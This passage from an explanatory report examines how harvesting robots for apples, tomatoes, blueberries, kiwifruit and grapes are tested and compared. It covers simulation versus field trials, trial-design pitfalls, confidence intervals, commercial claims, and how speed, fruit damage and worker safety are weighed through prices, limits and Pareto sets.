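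A plant's shape can matter as much as its physics. The pruning robot in *Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* learned in simulation and was then tested on real trees. It succeeded in 10 of 14 trials in one setting and 9 of 10 in another, but in only 5 of 14 where the tree's geometry did not match the assumptions made in training.

Simulation can also expose problems that a simple success rate would hide. In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting*, Bashir, Ghose and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to cut lettuce grown in narrow channels. The arm has to come in from the side because it could touch the channel if it dips too low. The team tested several versions of the reward on the same 200 simulated targets.

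| Version | Reached the target | Reached it by a safe path | Median distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 99% | 92% | 32 mm |
| Without the terms for approaching from the side | 100% | 73% | 25 mm |

The simpler reward does better on both measures of where the arm ends up, but it sends the arm along an unsafe path more than a quarter of the time. A simulator can check the height of the wrist and tool to within 2 mm at every step, which would take careful measurement on a real arm.

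In the physical test of 150 targets, the team went back to a simpler definition of success, counting any attempt that ended with the arm within 20 mm of the target, whatever path it took. The success rate was 94.7 percent, which can't be compared with the 92 percent in simulation because the definitions differ. Bashir and colleagues then tried the complete robot in a greenhouse, where it finished 124 of 144 harvests (86 percent).

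### Computing what nobody has measured yet

Designers often need to estimate a robot's performance before they have one to test. *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (Stölzle, Pagliarani and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a soft robot for picking greenhouse tomatoes and sorts the measurements by how well simulation can estimate them. Reach, cycle time, energy per pick and collision risk are fairly easy to estimate. Bruising is much harder, because it depends on the tomato's variety, ripeness and storage as well as grip pressure. Disturbance to the plant, ease of cleaning and long-term reliability also depend on conditions that are difficult to simulate.

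For the danger to people, they propose a deliberately pessimistic estimate:

worst-case pressure = highest estimated contact force ÷ smallest contact area

The designer calculates this for every collision the robot could have and keeps the highest value. The calculation can rule out a dangerous design before anyone builds the robot, but Stölzle and colleagues state that it doesn't replace physical collision tests.

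For bruising, the proposal for the tomato robot, which hasn't been built, is to work with a range of possible values and narrow it in stages. The team would first try grippers on artificial stalks that come off at a known force. It would then measure grip forces and slips on fruit fitted with sensors, and check for bruises after storage. Only the best designs would go on to a greenhouse trial. The order makes sense because each stage costs more than the last and resembles the real task more closely.

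They also warn against optimising too hard for simulated scores. Suppose a team simulates 100 gripper designs that would each pick 70 percent of real tomatoes, and the simulation's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The top score will average about 82 or 83 percent by luck. Simulating 1,000 designs would raise it to about 86 percent without improving the harvest. The team would have to test the top few designs on real tomatoes to discover this. Running the same simulation for longer wouldn't help if the errors come from the model itself.

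## How far do field-trial results carry over to commercial harvests?

A field trial avoids the simulator's errors, but it samples only certain plants in one place for a few days, with the developers standing by. A grower wants to know how the robot would do on other plants, all season, with ordinary farm staff. *Robotic Fruit Harvesting Systems* (Ghonimy and Abdel-Baky, 2026) reports that few robots work in real orchards so far, mainly because conditions there are so changeable. A team can address part of this problem by deciding before the trial what it will test and how.

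### What to decide before the first pick

| Decision | What can go wrong if the team leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Plants and cultivar | The team tests on the rows that suit the robot |
| Season | The trial covers one good week of a long harvest |
| Crop preparation | People clear the obstacles and the robot gets the credit |
| Exclusions | Bad stretches turn into "calibration" |
| Human help | Nobody counts how often an operator freed a stuck arm |
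| Stopping rule | The trial ends on a good day |
| Hand-picking comparison | Nobody knows what people would have achieved on the same plants |

One sentence is enough to describe the plants in a field trial. *About Smart Orchard*, a Washington State University page, describes a test orchard of Cosmic Crisp apples on M9/Nic29 rootstocks, trained as tall, narrow trees and planted 12 by 3 feet apart. A grower with wider trees can see from this that results from the test orchard may not apply to their own.

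The stopping rule can change the result a lot. A robot that succeeds in 80 percent of attempts has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding in at least 23 out of 25. If its developers make 25 attempts a day for up to four days and publish the first day that goes this well, the chance rises to 34 percent. They may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because it is easy to find a reason to discount the earlier days. Exclusions, such as the roughly 55 positions that the Michigan State team left out of its Washington results, can also change the result a lot without any intent to deceive.

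Prototypes need so much human help that it is easy to overlook. An operator drives the blueberry robot in *CLASP* between bushes by remote control, and another lines up the Michigan State robot at each tree. This is reasonable for a prototype, but a grower would have to pay the operator. A trial should therefore report the minutes of human help per hour, including driving time.

The fairest way to compare the robot with hand-picking is to randomly assign trees in the same rows to the robot or to people. Both should pick on the same day, and the same inspector should check the fruit without knowing whether the robot or a person picked it.

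### Who prepares the crop?

The 2014 sweet-pepper trials are too old to indicate what current robots can do, but they show the effect of crop preparation unusually clearly. *Performance Evaluation of a Harvesting Robot for Sweet Pepper* reports harvest success before and after people simplified the crop by removing leaves and clustered fruit.

| Gripper | Unmodified crop | Simplified crop |
|---|---|---|
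| Fin Ray | 6% | 26% |
| Lip-type | 2% | 33% |

The preparation made far more difference than the choice of gripper. The team was right to report both conditions, because the right-hand column alone would have suggested a mediocre robot, when it hardly worked at all in an ordinary greenhouse.

The grower's staff normally have to do the preparation. With the Lip-type gripper, preparation let the robot pick 31 more peppers per 100. Assuming a person takes five seconds to pick a pepper, this saves 155 seconds of hand picking. Preparation therefore saves labour only if it takes less than about 1.5 seconds for each of the 100 peppers, and removing leaves surely takes longer.

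Removing clustered fruit also changes what the success rate means. If people first remove 20 of 100 peppers and the robot harvests 33 percent of the remaining 80, it has harvested about 26 of the original 100.

A field trial can fairly include preparation that growers would do anyway. *Robotics in Precision Agriculture* (2026), a review in the journal *Robotics*, sets a sensible long-term goal of robots that work without simplification "beyond standard agronomic practice". Apple growers prune every year, so a trial in a well-pruned orchard is fair as long as the paper describes the pruning, which can greatly affect the success rate. *CLASP* cites an earlier apple robot from the Michigan State group that had a success rate of 82.4 percent in a well-pruned orchard and 65.2 percent in a dense one, with the same fruit detector.

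Kuga and colleagues, who built a tomato robot at the Japanese machinery maker Yanmar, want growers to standardise the shape of the plants, the width of the aisles and the position of obstacles. This could be worthwhile, especially in a new greenhouse, where the layout costs little to change. But the robot's cost should include any work the grower does only to accommodate it.

### Twenty-three clusters out of 25

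*CLASP* reported in September 2026 that a blueberry robot grasped 23 of 25 clusters (92 percent) by itself in a trial. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with that result, runs from about 75 to 98 percent. A robot at the bottom of that range would miss one cluster in four. The developers warn against treating the result as a full estimate of reliability.

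Even that interval is a little too narrow, because it assumes that the 25 attempts were independent. They came from only 10 bushes. Clusters on one bush share its leaves, its pruning and often the robot's parking position, so if the arm struggles with one cluster it will probably struggle with the next. A standard correction is

effective attempts = attempts ÷ (1 + (attempts per plant − 1) × similarity)

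where similarity is 0 if two picks from the same plant are no more alike than picks from different plants, and 1 if they always turn out the same. Each bush supplied 2.5 attempts on average. With an assumed similarity of 0.3, the 25 attempts are worth about 17 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 70 to 98 percent. At a similarity of 1, they would be worth only 10, one for each bush.

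In a large trial, this correction matters less than the number of orchards. The Michigan State team made 1,738 attempts at 195 positions in Washington, which would still be equivalent to about 970 independent attempts at a similarity of 0.1. But all the trees in one orchard share the same pruning crew, soil and week of weather. Suppose another robot's success rates in four orchards are 82, 76, 70 and 64 percent. The average is 73 percent, but the 95 percent prediction range for a fifth orchard runs from about 45 to 100 percent. Picking another thousand apples in each of the four would hardly narrow that range. Testing in eight orchards, with the same average and spread, would narrow it to about 54 to 92 percent.

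All ten blueberry bushes were also rabbiteyes on one research farm, although farms in the region grow southern highbush blueberries too.

In this trial, "success" meant grasping a cluster, even if the robot left some of its ripe berries behind. The results don't include how many it left. The paper calls the 92 percent both a "harvesting success rate" and a "grasping success rate", but only the second term is accurate. It also lists the 92 percent beside other robots' success rates for individual apples and strawberries, which measure something different.

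The robot may also never have attempted many of the clusters. The developers surveyed 72 clusters and found that only 29 were in view of the main camera, with leaves and stems hiding most of the rest. If the robot attempted only the visible clusters and grasped 92 percent of them, it would grasp about 37 percent of all clusters from one position. The developers suggest that moving the robot or adding a camera would raise that share.

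The speed comes from another test, in which people lined up the gripper with each cluster by hand. The gripper picked 32 berries a minute, compared with 55 for a human picker, or 58 percent as many. Counting only ripe berries, it picked about 29 to the human's 54, or 53 percent. The test measures the gripper's speed well but leaves out the time the robot spends finding clusters and moving its arm to them. If those steps took as long as the picking, the robot would work at 29 percent of a person's pace.

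The developers plausibly conclude that arm movement accounts for much of the cycle time, but they don't report a cycle time for the autonomous robot. The figures of 92 percent success and 58 percent of human speed therefore don't come from tests of the same machine.

### From model tomatoes to a greenhouse

Kuga and colleagues tested their tomato robot in simulation, then on artificial bunches, then in a commercial greenhouse.

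| Setting | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 43 fruit positions | The arm can reach the fruit at the right angle | 97.7% |
| 21 artificial bunches | The scissors go around the stalk | 71% |
| Greenhouse, 159 tomatoes | The suction pad holds the tomato | 68% |
| Greenhouse, 159 tomatoes | The robot cuts and stores the tomato | 45% |

Part of the fall from 71 to 45 percent comes from the definition of success rather than the move to a greenhouse. The model stalks could not be cut, so the robot only had to place its scissors correctly. The 71 percent is also uncertain, since it matches 15 of 21 bunches and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 86 percent. The team had also used the same bunches to improve the robot's success rate from 24 percent, so the robot was partly tuned to them.

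The artificial bunches were still useful because the team modelled them on real ones and could repeat the same test for months. The team learned that bunches are harder to pick from when they carry more fruit, or when the calyx, the green cap where the stalk joins, is hard to see.

The 97.7 percent in simulation is 42 of the 43 positions. The positions came from measurements of real tomatoes, but the team also used them to choose the arm's mounting. A greenhouse where the fruit hangs higher would need new measurements and perhaps a different mounting.

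In the greenhouse, the scissors sometimes missed the stalk because the software had misjudged which way the tomato was facing. In other cases, neighbouring fruit or branches blocked the way, or the robot was wrong about whether it had made the cut. Kuga and colleagues sum up the general condition for failure as

arm error + recognition error > gripper tolerance

Good results for each part of a robot don't guarantee a good result for the whole robot. Suppose the gripper tolerates an error of up to 10 mm. An arm that is 4 mm off and a camera system that is 8 mm off each pass their own tests, but if both errors point the same way, they add up to 12 mm and the pick fails.

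The 159 tomatoes were the "harvestable" ones on 200 bunches. If "harvestable" means all the ripe ones, 45 percent is a harvest success rate. If it means only the ripe ones within reach, the robot picked less than 45 percent of all the ripe tomatoes.

### Checklists and competitions

*Robotics in Precision Agriculture* proposes a reporting checklist with four required elements:

- which functions are automatic and which an operator performs
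- how the team calibrated its sensors, divided its data and chose the test environment
- the hazards, the safety mechanisms and what the robot does when something fails
- whether the data and code are available, with the key settings

The review also ranks test settings from least to most realistic, starting with the laboratory, then a greenhouse, one season in the open field, and several seasons or sites. It recommends testing software on sites and seasons absent from its training data. Many teams instead randomly split the images from one field campaign, which can put pictures of the same tree in both the training and test sets, so the test shows little about how the software would perform elsewhere.

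This is good advice, but the order suits apples better than tomatoes. A tomato robot will eventually work in a greenhouse, so trials over several seasons in different greenhouses would be more relevant than trials in any open field. The four elements also don't include a comparison with hand picking or a stopping rule, so a team could meet all four and still publish only the results from its best day.

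Competitions can solve that problem, because the organiser sets the rules and does the measuring. *Quantitative Benchmarking in Agricultural Robotics*, by Bertoglio, Fontana and colleagues, describes the European competition ACRE, which has two kinds of test. Functionality benchmarks check one ability, such as telling crops from weeds. Task benchmarks check a whole job on a real farm, where the result also depends on how well the parts work together. Teams can also enter remotely by running their software on data from the field events.

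ACRE concentrates on weeding, but *Tomato-Harvesting Robot Competition* (Ishii, Matsuo and colleagues, 2021) describes a Japanese contest in picking tomatoes automatically. Harvesting is harder to judge fairly, because a tomato that one team has picked is no longer there for the next. Organisers would have to prepare similar plants and assign them by lot. A competition is also short, so teams can send their best engineers to keep the robot running, which a farm can't do all season.

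### The Michigan State robot goes to market

Zhaojian Li and Kyle Lammers of Michigan State University founded AgriDynamics Robotics in 2025 to bring their apple-picking technology to market, according to the MSU Innovation Center's *Innovation of the Year*. Lammers argues there that existing robots were designed for ideal orchards, not commercial ones.

Clarridge (2026) reports in *Washington's next apple pickers could be robots with vacuum-powered fingers* that the company's harvester was still a prototype in October 2026. The company plans to refine it at a test farm that Reservoir, an agricultural technology venture, intends to open in Washington's Yakima Valley in spring 2027. The summary of a farm-radio item, AG Information Network of the West's *Agridynamics Robotics*, therefore seems optimistic when it says the picker "could soon be available".

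A shared test farm is a sensible way to get more evidence. Reservoir's pilot in Arizona gives start-ups access to 500 acres of commercial crops, according to Western Growers' *Reservoir Expands Specialty Crop Innovation Network to Arizona* (2026). Ines Hanrahan, who directs the Washington Tree Fruit Research Commission, told Clarridge that growers there won't invest in robots until someone has tested them locally. Hanrahan considers a robot unready for Washington until it has been through a growing season there. Published results for the Michigan State robot in Washington cover four sessions.

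Reservoir's founder, Danny Bernstein, told Clarridge that each of the robot's arms picks an apple in three to four seconds, nearly matching a skilled person. That is about twice as fast as the 7.53 seconds Zhu and colleagues measured in the orchard. The company's prototype may be that much faster, or someone may have mistaken the two-arm indoor time of 3.65 seconds for a one-arm time.

The comparison with people is doubtful too. MSU Innovation Center's *Apple of my AI* reports that an earlier version picked an apple in 3.6 seconds, or about one ton a day, while a skilled picker manages about six. If these are US tons, the apples weigh 200 grams each and the working day is eight hours, six tons is about 27,000 apples, or roughly one a second. An arm that needs three to four seconds per apple would take three to four times as long as a person, and a machine with two such arms would still be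 slower than one person.

Cycle time alone can overstate a robot's daily output. Under the same assumptions, the earlier robot would have picked 8,000 apples, or about 1.8 tons, in a day if it had picked one every 3.6 seconds without a pause. The university's estimate of one ton suggests that the robot spent a little under half the day on something other than picking.

MSU Innovation Center's *Harvesting Robot Cuts Farm Labor Costs By 20%* also reports a success rate of 85 percent and "minimum bruising", but doesn't give the cultivar, the number of apples or a definition of success. The success rate in the published field trials was about 80 percent. The difference could be due to a better robot, an easier orchard or a more generous way of counting retries.

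It is also unclear whether the 20 percent refers to all labour or only to harvesting, and whether it allows for the price of the robot. Clarridge cites Washington State University figures in which labour is 50 to 57 percent of the variable cost of growing apples. A 20 percent cut in all labour would therefore save about 10 to 11 percent of variable costs, before subtracting the price of the robot.

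### Tomato robots in working greenhouses

Greenhouse robots seem to be further along, partly because their season is longer. Lammers puts the apple harvest at 90 to 100 days a year, so a developer who finds a fault in October may have to wait until the following autumn to test the repair. Qiaogeli, a Hangzhou company, first tried picking kiwifruit outdoors, then switched to greenhouse tomatoes, which it can pick for ten months of the year. It started a pilot in Europe in 2026, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *17年前因杭州山水而留下 如今他的机器人正在欧洲温室大棚里摘番茄* (童, 2026).

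The report gives an "accuracy" of over 95 percent, about three seconds per tomato and a 50 percent saving in picking costs. Accuracy could mean the share of ripe tomatoes that the robot recognises, cuts cleanly or harvests, and these shares can differ a lot, as the Yanmar trial showed. The company expects a robot that costs about €100,000 to pay for itself in two years where labour costs €25 an hour. To do that, the robot would have to replace 4,000 hours of work, or one full-time picker for two years, even if repairs and supervision cost nothing.

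The Japanese developer Tokuiten has perhaps the most informative arrangement. *Japanese tomato grower takes harvesting robots into commercial greenhouse trials* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that staff at the company's own farm have used its cherry tomato robot in routine production since May 2026. In a five-hour run, the robot collects about half as much as one person picks. It therefore works at about half a person's speed if the person also picks for five hours, or about 80 percent if the person picks for an eight-hour day.

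Trials have also begun at two commercial growers. At Hibikinada Saien, which had a co-author on the paper about the tomato-picking contest, the partners have yet to set targets for picking speed, fruit quality and operating time. They should publish the targets before the results. At Inochio Farm Tahara, the plan is to run four robots in a 4,000-square-metre greenhouse.

The Inochio trial could show how many people are needed to look after the four robots. If each robot picks half as much as a person, and one person can look after all four, the farm gets two pickers' work for one worker's time. If one person can look after only two, the farm saves no labour.

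Another Japanese company, inaho, has been testing its tomato robot in the Netherlands. According to inaho (2024), a Dutch grower agreed to pay for the robot's harvesting from November 2023. A paying customer is better evidence than a demonstration, especially if the fee is close to the cost of hand picking, because the grower must then think the robot does the job. A grower might pay a token fee only out of curiosity.

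inaho also found that Dutch and Japanese growers differ in the colour at which they pick and in how often they harvest, as Tomatoworld, which hosted a demonstration of the robot, reports. A robot set up for Japanese growers could therefore pick too early or too late for Dutch ones. Its harvest success rate could fall simply because a different grower decides which tomatoes are ripe.

### "Less than 5% fruit damage"

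News reports usually omit most of what a reader needs to judge their claims. Xinhua's *Meet China's AI fruit picker and robot farm dog* (2026) presents a robot as harvesting grapes "with less than 5% fruit damage" and up to ten times the efficiency of humans. A short video for a general audience can't be expected to describe its methods, but a buyer would need to ask at least the following questions to interpret the damage claim.

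| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Is it 5 percent of berries or of bunches? | If one berry in 20 is damaged, almost every bunch may contain one |
| Which damage counts? | A split berry can rot, while a light scrape may not matter |
| When did someone inspect the grapes? | Some damage appears only after days in storage |
| How many bunches did they inspect? | A small sample can't rule out a higher rate |
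| What about grapes that fell? | A dropped bunch may never reach the inspector |
| How much damage did hand pickers do? | Some grapes may have been damaged before the harvest |
| Which grapes, and who prepared the vines? | Wine and table grapes have different standards, and leaves hide the stalks |

The first question makes the biggest difference. Suppose a bunch has 100 berries and damage strikes each one independently with a probability of 5 percent. The chance that a bunch has at least one damaged berry is

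1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Real damage is probably more concentrated, because a gripper that squeezes too hard crushes several neighboring berries. A seller of table grapes would care a lot whether the robot spoils a few berries in every bunch or one whole bunch in 20.

The sample needn't be very large. If an inspector finds no damage in 59 randomly chosen bunches, the inspector can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of all bunches are damaged. If any of the 59 are damaged, the inspector has to check more.

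The claim of "up to" ten times the efficiency is harder to use because it describes the best case, perhaps a few minutes on ideal vines, and the average could be far lower. Efficiency might also mean bunches per hour, bunches per worker or cost per tonne. A large machine with several arms could pick more bunches per hour than one person and still cost more per tonne.

### What a season's log would add

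Records from a whole season would make most of these questions easier to answer. *Robotics in Precision Agriculture* notes that developers report uptime and recovery from failures inconsistently. It argues that a claim of commercial readiness should ideally be based on data from several sites or seasons, with clear reporting of reliability, supervision and safety procedures.

A useful log would record the hours the robot was scheduled to work, the hours it ran, the length of each human intervention, and the amount of fruit the packer accepted. Suppose a robot picks 410 apples an hour while running, as in the earlier estimate for the Michigan State machine. If it runs for 70 percent of its scheduled hours and the packer accepts 90 percent of its fruit, the grower gets about 260 saleable apples per scheduled hour. A trial held on a few good afternoons would miss most of the difference between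 410 and 260.

Business news is a poor substitute for such a log. Clarridge cites recent job cuts at Carbon Robotics, which makes laser weeders, as a warning that promising farm technology may not become a profitable business. But a company with a good robot can run short of money, and investment can keep one with a poor robot going for years. Even when a harvesting company closes and explains why, growers would learn more from its records of breakdowns and rejected fruit. Tokuiten could set an example by publishing these records, since its staff have run the robot as part of their normal work since May.

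## How are speed, losses, damage and safety weighed against each other?

A season's log would give a grower many numbers for deciding whether to buy the robot and how fast to run it, but improving one number often worsens another. Soft grippers, for example, reduce damage but often slow the robot down, as Ghonimy and Abdel-Baky note. Somebody has to decide how many extra seconds are acceptable to avoid a bruise. They can put a price on each result, set limits on the harmful ones, or publish the options and let the grower choose.

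### Pricing every result

A *weighted sum* multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up, with negative weights for costs and harm:

score = (weight₁ × result₁) + (weight₂ × result₂) + …

If the weights are prices, the score is an amount of money. Suppose a sound apple is worth $0.30, a downgraded one $0.10, and machine time costs $0.01 a second. At these prices, two hypothetical robots compare as follows.

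| Per picked apple | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 s | 8 s |
| Share downgraded | 10% | 2% |
| Average value of the fruit | $0.28 | $0.296 |
| Cost of machine time | $0.05 | $0.08 |
| **Earnings** | **$0.23** | **$0.216** |
| Share of picks that damage a spur | 20% | 5% |
| Charge at $0.20 per damaged spur | $0.04 | $0.01 |
| **Earnings after the charge** | **$0.19** | **$0.206** |

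Robot A ranks ahead of robot B only if the grower values each damaged spur at less than about 9 cents, and few growers could say whether a spur is worth 5 cents or 20. Leaving spur damage out of the comparison amounts to valuing spurs at zero, which favors A. A's spur damage is plausible, since an apple robot from 2017 had a spur damage rate of 26 percent.

The ranking also depends on the price of time, here one cent a second, or $36 an hour. If the machine cost less than about $19 an hour, B would rank first even without the charge for spurs.

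Earnings per apple are the right measure only if the robot has time to finish the orchard. If the season is so short that fruit will rot on the trees, earnings per hour are the better measure. After the spur charge, A earns about $137 an hour and B about $93, so A is ahead again.

A weighted sum is still the natural choice where real prices exist, as for grades of fruit. It gives a single ranking and lets a large gain in speed make up for a few extra bruises.

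### Setting limits

The second method maximises one result and puts limits on the others:

maximise throughput, subject to downgraded fruit ≤ d and damaged spurs ≤ s

If the limits are 5 percent for downgraded fruit and 10 percent for spurs, only robot B qualifies. If they are raised to 10 and 20 percent, both robots qualify, and A ranks first because it is faster. Munn ranks simulated apple harvesters in this way, with limits on snapped branches and dropped fruit.

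Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using limits instead of fixed weights when training neural networks, and much of their case applies to robots. A weight sets how much of one goal to trade for another but doesn't set the level of either, so a team that needs damage below 5 percent has to guess a weight, measure the damage and try again. In one of their examples, finding a weight that removed about half of a network's connections took seven training runs. For a harvesting robot, each try could take another day in the orchard.

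Some settings can't win under any weights. Suppose one robot has three speeds.

| Setting | Apples per hour | Downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 10% |
| Medium | 480 | 7% |
| Slow | 400 | 2% |

Suppose each setting's score is apples per hour minus w points for each percent of fruit downgraded. The medium setting then beats fast only if w is above 40 and beats slow only if w is below 16, so it never ranks first. But a grower whose buyer rejects loads with more than 7 percent downgraded fruit would want the medium setting.

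Limits also make the verdict change abruptly at the threshold. A robot that downgrades 5.1 percent of its apples fails a 5 percent limit however fast it is, while one that downgrades 1 percent gets no credit for staying well below the limit. A robot that meets the limit in one orchard may also fail it in the next. Ramirez and colleagues recommend weights for preferences and limits for requirements that cannot be traded away. On that view, light bruising should usually be a weighted penalty, and a buyer's rejection threshold should be a limit.

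### Leaving the choice to the grower

A developer can also publish the results for several settings, leaving out a setting only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining settings form the *Pareto set*.

All three speeds in the table pass this test. A cider grower might choose the fast one and a grower of soft-skinned dessert apples the slow one, without the developer having to guess what either values.

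The developer has to test every setting properly, though, because a small trial can eliminate the wrong one. In the storage test by Zhu and colleagues, the faster setting had less of every kind of damage they list, though sometimes only slightly less. The method would therefore eliminate the slow setting, but three batches per speed are too few to justify that. Adding measures also makes the method less useful, because a robot that is worst on nine measures stays in the set if it is best on the tenth.

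### Why a kiwifruit robot can lose only one fruit in 20

A limit doesn't have to be arbitrary, because prices can help to set it. Ting (2018), in *Comparison between Selective and Non-selective Kiwifruit Harvesters for Economic Viability*, a master's thesis at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, calculates how much fruit a robot can lose before hand picking becomes cheaper. The robot breaks even when

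cost of hand picking alone = value of fruit the robot loses + cost of hand-picking what it leaves

An average green kiwifruit was worth about 16 New Zealand cents to the grower and a gold one about 30. Harvesting a fruit of either kind by hand cost about 1 cent, including tractors and managers.

A simple estimate gives nearly the same thresholds as Ting's full calculation. Each fruit the robot takes off the vine saves 1 cent in hand-picking costs, and each green fruit it drops or spoils wastes 16 cents. The robot therefore breaks even when it loses about one green fruit in 16, so 94 percent must be good. For gold fruit, it can lose one in 30, so 97 percent must be good. Ting's thresholds are 95 percent for green and slightly over 97 percent for gold.

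These thresholds already allow for people picking what the robot leaves. The share of the crop that the robot reaches cancels out in the shortcut, because picking half as much fruit halves both the savings and the losses. Ting also finds that this share has little effect. But the green threshold is about a point stricter than the shortcut gives, because people take longer to pick scattered leftovers.

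The 95 percent threshold is a share of the fruit that the robot detaches. It is not a harvest success rate, because a robot that left half the crop on the vine could meet it. Ting calculates it by multiplying three shares: fruit that the robot keeps hold of, fruit without a stem (which could puncture other kiwifruit) and fruit without damage. The 2018 robot scored 86.4, 93.8 and 96.0 percent, which multiply to about 78 percent. If the three shares were equal, each would have to exceed 98 percent to reach the threshold.

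Counting every fruit with a stem as a total loss seems too strict, since a packer might be able to remove the stem later. But the threshold is also too lenient, because it leaves out the robot's price, running costs and speed. Ting's estimate of the savings from a robot that reaches 90 percent of the green fruit does not subtract the robot's price or running costs.

| Share of detached fruit that is good | Saving per hectare |
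|---|---|
| 99% | NZ$2,024 |
| 95% | NZ$96 |
| 90% | −NZ$2,314 |

At the threshold, almost no money is left to pay for the machine. Each further percentage point lost costs about NZ$480 per hectare, while picking a whole hectare by hand costs about NZ$3,400. Even raising pickers' pay from NZ$21 to NZ$30 an hour lowers the green threshold only to about 94 percent.

Ting puts the value of green kiwifruit at 32 times the cost of the picking labour, compared with about 18 times for sweet peppers, 10 for apples and 2 to 3 for strawberries. A robot could therefore lose a larger share of these other crops than of kiwifruit and still save money, and for strawberries the share could be much larger.

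### How much is an apple robot worth?

The most detailed recent analysis, *Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands* (Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much a grower could pay for a robot. It models a nine-armed machine picking Gala apples in Washington State, with each arm picking an apple every 5 seconds. The robot picks 60 percent of the crop and people pick the rest. In the model, 75 percent of the robot's apples are good enough for the fresh market, compared with 80 percent of hand-picked apples.

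The robot lowers revenue by $999 an acre but saves $1,247 in variable costs, so the grower gains $248 an acre. That gain would pay for a robot costing $79,046 over ten years on 40.5 acres, at 5 percent interest. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each kind of improvement is worth.

| Robot | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $79,046 |
| Picks 80% of the crop instead of 60% | $113,190 |
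| Takes 3 s per apple instead of 5 | $155,281 |
| Adds 2.5 points of damage instead of 5 | $169,841 |
| Adds 7.5 points of damage instead of 5 | −$11,749 |

Halving the extra damage is worth more than either of the other improvements. But making one improvement can affect the others. Charlton and colleagues note that faster picking often causes more bruising.

When a robot is slow and rough, raising its harvest success rate costs the grower money. For a robot that takes 6 seconds per apple and causes 7.5 points of extra damage, the break-even price falls from −$45,454 if it picks half the crop to −$58,693 if it picks 80 percent.

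The cost of having people pick the leftover fruit matters much more here than in the kiwifruit calculation. Charlton and colleagues assume that people pick the remaining apples as quickly as they would pick a full tree, so the leftovers take 48 hours per acre. If the sparse fruit cut their picking speed by a fifth, they would need 60 hours, and the extra wages would cancel the entire $248 gain. The model also treats every apple the robot misses as still hanging. At the same prices, knocking about 3 percent of the crop to the ground would cancel the gain too.

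The assumed speed is also optimistic, because it requires nine arms to pick nine times as fast as one. In Ting's kiwifruit trials, one arm working alone took 3.31 seconds per fruit, and four arms together took 2.78. Each additional second per apple lowers the apple robot's break-even price by about $38,000, and the price reaches zero at roughly 7 seconds per arm. The Michigan State robot's arms took 7.53 seconds in the orchard.

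Honeycrisp apples sell for more but bruise more easily, and the baseline robot loses $353 per acre on them compared with hand picking. The robot would justify a price of $150,000 only if it added at most 1.7 points of damage.

In *Evaluation Report*, Tummers (2026) reports a similar result from a Dutch field test of Munckhof's apple robot in the 2025 season. Faster picking had lowered the robot's cost per kilogram since the previous year, but hand picking was still cheaper. NXTGEN Hightech's *Open Field Cultivation* reports that the robot picks an apple about every 6.5 seconds and harvests about half the apples on a tree, with a goal of 3 to 4 seconds and 70 percent.

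If the whole machine picks one apple every 6.5 seconds and an apple weighs 200 grams, the robot picks about 110 kg an hour. The people in the Washington model pick about 280 kg. Even at its target speed, the robot would pick only 180 to 240 kg an hour, so it would have to cost less per hour than a picker to compete. Tummers concludes that the robot needs more arms as well as more speed.

### Should an injury have a price?

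If a developer adds injuries to the weighted sum, a more dangerous setting can still score better than a safer one. Suppose a robot that doesn't slow down near people seriously injures someone once in 100,000 working hours, and the developer prices an injury at $1 million. At 410 apples an hour, injuries would cost 2.4 cents per apple. Not slowing down would still score better if it saved 3 seconds per apple, worth 3 cents.

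Raising the price to $2 million would reverse that result, but the method would still be wrong because the grower and the developer would keep the 3 cents while the worker would suffer the injury. A price can also easily be lowered without anyone noticing. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, whereas relaxing a stated limit is a visible change that others can check and contest. The risk of injury should therefore have a stated limit instead of a price.

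An economist might reply that any such limit still tolerates some risk and implicitly puts a price on preventing injuries, since a greater separation distance means more stops. Suppose that tightening the limit from one injury in 100,000 hours to one in 200,000 costs $5 an hour in lost picking. Over 200,000 hours, that is $1 million to prevent one injury. Whoever chooses between the two limits is in effect deciding whether preventing an injury is worth that much.

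This reply is correct, and it is a good reason to publish the tolerated risk and how much speed is lost by staying within it. But it doesn't justify letting each developer or grower redo the calculation whenever apple prices rise. Regulators and standards bodies can weigh the lost speed against the risk once, in public and with workers represented, and then hold every robot to the result.

### Who sets the weights?

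Market prices set some of these weights. Charlton and colleagues value a bin of fresh-market apples at $481 and a bin sent to processing at $64.75, so a packer's grading determines most of an apple's value.

Higher wages also make it rational for growers to accept more bruised fruit from a robot. If the robot costs $150,000, the grower breaks even at 1 percentage point of extra damage when pickers cost $15.32 an hour, and at 7.5 points when they cost $26.34.

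Even with fixed prices, a picking speed that suits one apple variety may be too fast for another. The Michigan State robot left 2 percent of EverCrisp apples below the top grade and 15.3 percent of Pink Lady. At the prices in the two-robot example, that difference would cost 2.7 cents per apple.

Developers set the remaining weights, often implicitly. Renfu Lu's team expects to cut its robot's time per apple from four or five seconds to two or three, according to *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate*. Having a public target for speed but none for spur damage leads engineers to prioritize speed. The people who would work beside the robot have the least influence on the weights, and they appear in both break-even models only as a cost.

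### What the developer gets paid for

Some companies sell their robots, some rent them out for a fixed fee, and others charge for the fruit they pick. The start-up DailyRobotics focuses on selling harvesting as a service but is open to selling machines, according to AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race with robot that can pick 2–3x faster*. A developer that runs its own robots as a service will tune them to whatever the contract pays for.

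Robot A picks 720 apples an hour and robot B picks 450. The table gives the developer's hourly income from each robot under five invented contracts.

| Contract | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| $40 per hour | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| $0.08 per picked apple | $57.60 | $36.00 |
| $0.08 per sound apple | $51.84 | $35.28 |
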